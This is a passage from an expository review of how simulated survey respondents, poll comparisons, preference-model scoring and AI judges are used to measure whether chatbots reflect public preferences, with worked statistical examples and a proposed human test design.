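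*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates several viewpoints for each demographic group and averages the predicted answers. It uses no survey answers for training, but it has since achieved lower error than Prompts to Proxies with all four language models tested. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, partly because the predictions were worse for larger groups. Correct population weights should give the better result, so the group estimates themselves must be poor.

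### Simulated people are too predictable

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) wrote profiles of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile used 31 facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and 21 statements about their values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person, and the researchers examined how these answers differed from the person's own.

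Their main measure was how much variance in answers the profile predicts, averaged over the 15 questions on a scale where the total variance of people's answers is 1. They also reported R², the share of each source's own variance that the profile predicts. The two measures differ for the models because their answers varied less overall than people's did.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
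|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Variance that the profile predicts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance that it doesn't predict | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Share giving the most common answer | 29.8% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Answers from people who share a profile still spread about 90% as widely as everybody's (the square root of 0.808), while GPT-5-mini's answers for a given profile spread only 38% as widely. Running GPT-5-mini again on the same profiles didn't restore the missing variety, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the unpredicted variation among people.

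The facts that best predicted the models' answers also differed from those that best predicted people's. On whether governments should reduce income differences, a person's belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers but only 14% of the predictable part of people's, for whom country mattered most. The models gave the most weight to whichever fact sounded most like the question. Some kinds of people were also almost absent from the simulated responses. For example, one in five real respondents was "not at all interested" in politics, compared with one in a thousand simulated ones. These may be the same people whom surveys and rating platforms struggle to recruit, so simulation could fail for the people a developer needs it to represent.

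Some of the unpredicted variation among people is careless or unstable answering, which nobody would want to copy. But this can't account for the whole gap, because even if half the variation in people's answers were random error, the corrected human R² would be about 0.38, far below the models'. The study used only two fairly small models and one style of prompt, which called each person a "consumer" and always put the values just before the question. Stronger models might do better.

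Other studies have found similar distortions. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with an American survey and found that simulated people's attitudes were much more tightly linked to one another than real people's. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found that six models covered the range of real people's combinations of answers less well than a method that drew each answer separately at random from the survey's overall results.

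Simulated respondents are more accurate when they are based on more detailed profiles. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes a study of 1,052 Americans in which simulations based on demographic profiles predicted 60.4% of answers correctly, and those based on interviews and earlier survey answers predicted 72.8%. When asked again, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. But the more detailed profiles required interviewing each person first, so the method can't stand in for people nobody has reached.

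### What a preference model would learn

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second prefer answer A. Suppose also that simulated members follow their profiles too closely, so 95% of the first group and 5% of the second choose A. Overall support for A is 50% in both cases, so a developer who checked only the total would not notice that the simulation exaggerated the difference between the groups.

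A preference model trained on the first group's real choices would score A about 0.41 points higher than B, while one trained on its simulated choices would score A 2.94 points higher. With β at 0.1, tuning would multiply the original odds of A over B by about 58 using the real choices and by about 6 trillion using the simulated ones. The 40% of the group who prefer B would practically never get it. Simulated data is therefore most dangerous for group-specific models, although developers are most tempted to use it for small groups.

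PLURAL avoids part of this problem because each of its simulated raters starts from a real person's answers and so keeps some of that person's individuality. But it probably creates a milder version of the problem by assuming that the survey answer determines which reply the person would choose in every comparison, though people sometimes choose against their stated values.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that individual accuracy shouldn't be the main test of simulated respondents when they are used to study whole populations. This is reasonable for estimating a single share, such as the percentage of people who prefer one answer. The argument is weaker for training a preference model, which has to learn how strongly people prefer one answer as well as which answer most of them prefer.

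### Tracing the errors

*Total Simulated Survey Error* (Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the survey researcher's inventory of errors to simulations. Suchecki and Florès describe the framework as assigning each error to the design stage that caused it. In a test on votes in the 2024 American presidential election, the choice that mattered most was whether profiles included attitudes such as party identification. Pollsters never face that choice, because real respondents already have attitudes. The table applies the same reasoning to simulated raters.

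| Stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Choosing profiles | The mixture of simulated people differs from the target population |
| Describing people | The profile leaves out whatever drives the preference |
| Asking the question | The order of facts or answer options changes the choice |
| Recording the answer | Software misreads or drops some replies |
| Weighting | Weights designed for a human survey correct errors that the simulation doesn't share |

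Errors from different stages can offset one another, so correcting only one can make the estimate worse. In an example from Hou and Wang, two groups each make up half the population, and 30% of one and 70% of the other agree with a statement, so the true figure is 50%. The simulation draws 70% of its respondents from the first group and overstates agreement by 10 points in both groups. Its estimate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52%, close to the true figure. Weighting the groups correctly raises the estimate to 60%, because the excess of respondents from the first group no longer offsets the overstated agreement.

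Generating more simulated answers makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. If the true share is 45% and a model generates "yes" half the time, a 95% confidence interval from 100 answers will contain the true share 81% of the time. With 1,000 answers, that falls to 11%.

### Why Pew interviews only people

Pew has tested simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its published polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that the simulations estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Hou and Wang report an average error of about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) shows that the simulations also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

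In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods, raises two objections to simulated respondents. The first is their accuracy, which Kennedy accepts may improve. The second would remain even if it did, because polls exist to give people a voice and to tell leaders about hardships they might otherwise miss. This second objection also applies to rater pools that are meant to represent the public, because simulating an Indian rater doesn't give any Indian citizen a say.

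Like Pew, Prolific earns its income from interviewing people. Its researchers also compared simulations with a survey of 996 Americans. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating individuals from demographic profiles tripled the error compared with asking the model for the overall result. The commercial interest is a reason for some caution, but Suchecki and Florès's results point the same way.

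### When simulation is defensible

Simulated respondents are most useful before real data collection begins. They can flag an ambiguous question cheaply, and a developer can then use cognitive interviews to find out whether it confuses people too. They can also help choose which wordings to test. Hou and Wang describe research in which GPT-4's forecasts of the effects in American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The forecasts were too large, though. Real effects rose by only about 0.56 points for each point forecast. A developer who planned an experiment around an effect nearly twice its true size would need roughly three times as many raters as expected.

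Simulated answers can also make a human sample go further, through the prediction-powered inference described earlier. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 people at random from the target population and knows all their profiles, but can afford to ask only 100 of them, also chosen at random, whether they prefer answer A. A model predicts everyone's choice. Of the 100 people, 54% choose A, while the model's average prediction is 70% for them and 66% for the other 900. The corrected estimate is

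54% + λ × (66% − 70%)

where λ sets how far to trust the predictions. With λ at 0.9, the estimate is 50.4%. The model greatly overestimates support for A, but this does no harm because only the difference between its two averages counts. That difference suggests that the 100 people happened to like A slightly more than the rest.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the predictions and people's real choices. With the best value of λ,

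equivalent number of people = n / (1 − ρ² × M / (n + M))

where n is the number of people asked and M is the number with predictions only. In Hou and Wang's example, ρ is 0.6 and the 100 answers are worth 148. If ρ were 0.28, as for Gemini in the European study, they would be worth only 108, and the best λ would be about 0.27. Setting λ to 1 would then do harm, leaving the 100 answers worth about 69. The gains in practice have been small too: in one test on a dietary survey, a tuned correction raised the effective sample size by about 14%, while the full correction lowered precision.

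The correction works only if the people asked are a random sample of the target population. If they are volunteers, their bias carries over to the estimate, and if nobody from a group can be reached, the predictions for that group can't be corrected. Developers should also disclose their use of simulated answers. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a task force report from the American pollsters' association, proposes a framework for such disclosures and evaluates AI tools by their effect on total survey error.

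Correcting an average also doesn't change the individual simulated comparisons, so a preference model trained on them still learns from the exaggerated ones. To measure the model's error, the developer needs real choices from each group.

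## Checking a trained model against the public's views

Published polls already contain thousands of people's answers, so the easiest way to check a trained model is to ask it the same questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using a dataset called OpinionQA. They asked nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%, and compared the result with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

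Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, takes account of the order of the options. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With N options,

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Here is an invented example with four options.

| Source | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Distance | Alignment |
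|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Equal guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Both models misplace 30% of their probability, but model 1 misplaces it by one step on the answer scale and model 2 by three.

All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any of the nine models. The OpenAI models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, who resembled InstructGPT's contractors. One model's answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The models are now long out of date, and the study matters mainly for its method. Santurkar and colleagues offered it as a way to examine models rather than as a score to maximise, because a model that perfectly copied public opinion would also copy the public's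 prejudices.

### What a high score can hide

Equal guesses score 0.83 in the table, although they contain no information about the public. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows how much this matters. The study gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and found that the models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options to remove this bias, models without instruction training gave nearly equal probabilities to every option, whatever the question. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the government's figures than to equal guesses on only 6 of the 25 questions.

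Alignment scores can produce misleading group rankings. A model that always splits 50/50 on yes-or-no questions has an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55/45, but only 0.70 with a group that splits 80/20. It would seem to represent the first group better, even though its answers don't depend on what either group thinks. In the Pew polls, low-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and Santurkar and colleagues had found these groups closest to models without human-feedback training. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, gave the least evenly spread answers.

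Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, but reordering can't fix a score that is higher when a model guesses each option equally often. The government survey is an odd test of a language model because it asks about facts such as a person's sex and health insurance, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in Pew's polls and in international opinion surveys. Their critique of the group rankings is therefore convincing.

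Later studies have dealt with several of these problems. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the answer scale for half of the samples, because reversing it moved its small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, measure how much better a model does than equal guesses:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal guesses' distance from people)

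Distance is the share of probability placed on the wrong options, regardless of how many steps off they are. In the table, the distance is 30% for model 1 and 20% for equal guesses, so model 1 scores −50 despite its alignment of 0.90. The benchmark itself averages the denominator over a whole dataset. The best of 45 models scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Newer models may do better. Hu and colleagues also asked instruction-trained models to state a percentage for each option, and these percentages matched people's answers better than the letter probabilities did.

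A harder baseline to beat gives every group the average answers across all groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared models with this baseline on four questions from the World Values Survey, with up to 687 narrowly defined groups in five countries. The tests covered recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and versions of some models trained on German or Mexican survey answers. The baseline was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 tests.

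They also checked whether the groups that resembled each other in the survey resembled each other in the models' answers. The typical correlation was only 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many of the groups are probably small, and chance variation in their survey answers would lower the correlation even for a perfect model, but it is unlikely to explain a figure this low. In the tests that sampled full answers, training on Mexican data moved models closer to the Mexican average, but they still represented differences within Mexico about as poorly as before. A developer who checked only national averages would therefore have judged the training a success.

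The way a model produces its answers also affects how closely they match the public's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared small models' answers with survey answers from six countries. When one model explained its reasoning first and Libovický sampled many answers, they were about as close to Americans' answers as those of people in other Western countries are. When the same model always took the most probable next word, its answers were further from Americans' than Iranians' answers are.

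Even a careful comparison with polls doesn't test whether a preference model has learned which replies people prefer. If 60% of people support a policy, it doesn't follow that they want a chatbot to support it, and CoVal's participants often wanted both sides. A poll comparison can reveal that a model's answers are lopsided, but only people's choices between replies can show which ones they prefer. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also reviews evidence that different ways of extracting an answer from the same model can give conflicting results.

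### Giving poll questions to preference models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the poll method to seven publicly available preference models. Elle had each model score every answer option as if it were a reply to the question, then converted the scores into shares:

share for an option = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all options

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 become 63%, 23% and 14%.

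Elle compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups to 493 OpinionQA questions and, separately, with PRISM. Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and it depended more on the preference model than on the group. But the models tended to match the same groups best. When the OpinionQA groups were ranked by alignment, the average correlation between models' rankings was 0.67, with 0.91 among income groups and 0.30 among ethnic groups. The best-matched groups included Southerners and people with less formal education.

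Elle concludes that preference models share social biases. That may be right, but several models could also appear to favour the same groups because they score all the options fairly equally. Such scores would align best with groups whose answers to Pew are most evenly spread, and people on low incomes, who are one of those groups, also ranked well. Subtracting the alignment that equal scores would achieve with each group would help to separate the two explanations.

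The differences between the models may also partly reflect the scale of their scores. Doubling the three scores above leaves their order unchanged but changes the shares to 84%, 11% and 4%. A bare option such as "A very good thing" also looks little like the replies that preference models are trained on, so their scores for it may be unreliable.

Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by adding a description of a person, an instruction to answer as that person, or a question and answer about the person's background. The effects were small, and most models matched a group better without the added text, as expected of models trained on anonymous comparisons. Elle collected most of the data in 2024 and used one question format in the main experiments, so newer models might respond differently.

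### OpenAI's public-input study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the earlier study that supplied CoVal's prompts. Participants judged replies instead of policies. As in CoVal, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of up to 20 prompts. Three replies were meant to reflect different opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

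People agreed with the GPT-5 ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher, unlike the automated system, noticed that people would value a reply that picked up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or practicality. It was cautious partly because looser rules might enable large-scale manipulation and a model might misjudge a user's intent. It also noted that participants judged replies in isolation, so someone ranking replies to a request for erotica, for example, might not have thought about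 children's safety.

By survey standards, this was a useful pilot but a weak measure of world opinion. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 in each of the other countries. Even with random selection, a sample of 37 people has a margin of error of ±16 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Participants could explain their rankings in their own language but had to read English, which in Mexico or Japan excludes most people and favours those with more education. OpenAI acknowledges this selection bias.

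OpenAI also deliberately chose prompts on subjects where people might disagree. The 80% agreement therefore applies to those prompts and could be higher or lower for everyday requests. OpenAI's account doesn't define agreement precisely. If it means the share of pairs that people and GPT-5 put in the same order, a random ranking would reach about 50%.

A more serious complication is that GPT-5 had already been trained on human preferences, so it might have predicted the popular reply regardless of what was in the Model Spec. OpenAI accepts that this training probably influenced the rankings. A simple control would be to repeat the exercise without the Model Spec, or with some of its rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, researchers could infer little about the Model Spec from that figure. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether they supported the final proposals.

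In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States directly about principles. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. People were less keen on adjusting answers to reduce bias or to portray a better society, particularly in Germany. Surveys like this can include far more people per country, but respondents can easily endorse "safety" without considering which replies it would rule out. Rankings of real replies reveal those trade-offs, so a developer has good reason to use both methods.

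### Individual choices and population totals

A developer with fresh human judgements still has to decide what counts as a good prediction. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, and 70% of one and 30% of the other prefer reply A, so overall support is 50%.

| Model | Prediction for group 1 | Prediction for group 2 | Predicted total | Individual choices guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
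| X | 75% | 35% | 55% | 70% |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

X predicts individuals much better than Y, but Y gets the total exactly right because its large errors cancel out. X's small errors point in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. Weighting can't resolve this difference because the two groups already have their correct weights.

In a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Shira describes the same problem in choosing a regression for MRP, the method of estimating opinion from many small population cells. Kuh and colleagues (2023) found that ranking models by their individual errors, even when weighted to match the population, gave quite a different order from ranking them by their errors on the population total. The true total is normally unknown, so Kennedy and colleagues (2024) used a post-stratified survey estimate in its place. They then had to test the models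 on data held back from fitting, because otherwise the model that copied the survey most closely, including its random noise, would have scored best.

Studies of simulated respondents have found the same conflict. In one case reported in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), giving a model more complete profiles made its individual predictions worse but its overall distribution better, because two opposite errors both shrank. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models reproduced a group's spread of answers far better than any individual's answer, and reweighting to population shares barely changed the result.

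Neither measure is enough to check a preference model. A model that predicts 50% for every pair might match the public's average across all pairs but would be useless for training a chatbot. The better test compares the predicted share with the weighted human share on each pair, and then within each group. Accuracy alone can miss errors in those shares, as in the PAIR experiment, where calibration changed but F1 barely moved.

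### Error from AI judges

Asking people about every new version of a model is expensive, so developers often have another AI model judge the replies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends total survey error to such tests under the name total evaluation error. The usual margin of error reflects the limited number of test items but not the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. In a simplified version,

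variance of the result = variance between items / number of items + variance between judges / number of judges

Suppose a result has a standard deviation of 50 points between items and 3 points between judges. With one judge and 100 items, the usual margin of error, which includes only the variation between items, is ±9.8 points. The full margin, which also includes the variation between judges, is ±11.4. With 2,000 items, the usual margin shrinks to ±2.2, but the full margin is still ±6.3. Using three judges would reduce the full margin to ±4.0. Adding items therefore makes the usual margin more misleading, because it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of judge.

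Messing analysed 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each scored by three AI judges using five versions of the instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one version of the instructions contained the average across all judges and versions only 78% of the time. In a separate safety test, differences involving the judges accounted for about 73% of the variance in the result, while the wording of the instructions had almost no effect on its own.

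Averaging over judges and instructions also raised agreement with human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between two replies.

Accounting for differences between judges could change a conclusion. In the DemPO experiment, GPT-5.2 was the only judge, and the interval for the soft panel's narrow win ran from 50.6% to 53.4%. If the result varied between judges by just 1 point, the interval would widen to about 49.6% to 54.4%, which includes a tie at 50%.

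As with human raters, averaging across AI judges can't remove an error they all share, such as a bias towards long replies. To correct such errors, a developer still needs human judgements on a random sample of the test set.

### Designing a better test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether American adults prefer its new chatbot to the old one, and whether its preference model predicts their choices. The developer could recruit 1,200 members of a probability panel who did not contribute to the training data.

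The developer would draw 200 prompts at random from recent requests, with users' permission, and remove any that closely resemble training prompts. It could add a set on divisive subjects, but should report those results separately. Each person would compare the two chatbots' replies to 20 of the 200 prompts, in random order and without knowing which chatbot wrote which. That gives 24,000 judgements, or 120 for each prompt.

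Treating those judgements as independent gives a margin of about ±0.6 points for the overall result. But each person made 20 of them, and the earlier correlation of 0.05 between a person's judgements widens the margin to ±0.9. The prompts are also a sample. If support for the new chatbot varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, including that variation widens the margin to ±2.9. Doubling the number of people would barely reduce it, but spreading the same 24,000 judgements over 400 prompts would cut it to about ±2.1.

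Unequal weights widen these margins of error further. A bootstrap is a practical way to account for all these sources of uncertainty. The developer repeatedly draws people and prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each drawn person's judgements on the drawn prompts, recalculates the weights and records the result. The spread of those results gives the confidence interval.

The same judgements can test the preference model. With 120 people per prompt, the observed share on an evenly divided pair has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so even a perfect model would typically miss by that much. The developer should allow for this error when judging the model, and should also compare the model with simply predicting 50% for every pair. If the model makes separate predictions for different groups, the developer should also compare these with using the overall share for every group,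 because a model that does no better than that has learned nothing useful about how groups differ.

Reporting results by group requires enough raters in each group. If a group supplies 120 of the 1,200 raters, its margin of error is about ±2.8 points, before adding the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so a 2-point gap between groups could easily be due to chance. Choosing the groups in advance prevents the developer from searching dozens of them for a flattering or alarming result.

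Publication should cover everything that another team would need to repeat the test or dispute it:

- the target population, the sampling frame, the languages and the response rate
- the exact question, the layout of the screen and how the developer chose the prompts
- the model versions, their settings and any AI judges with their instructions
- the weights, the effective sample size and the rules for excluding raters
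- the results for each prompt and group, including ties and "don't know" answers, with enough protection to prevent anyone from identifying the raters

The developer should also report how many versions it tested. Messing cites evidence that 27 private versions of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before its launch, with only the best score made public. With a single AI judge and a typical number of comparisons, Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add 41 Elo points, enough to make a chatbot appear to beat an equal rival 56% of the time. Averaging over several judges and sets of instructions reduces the gain to 7 points.
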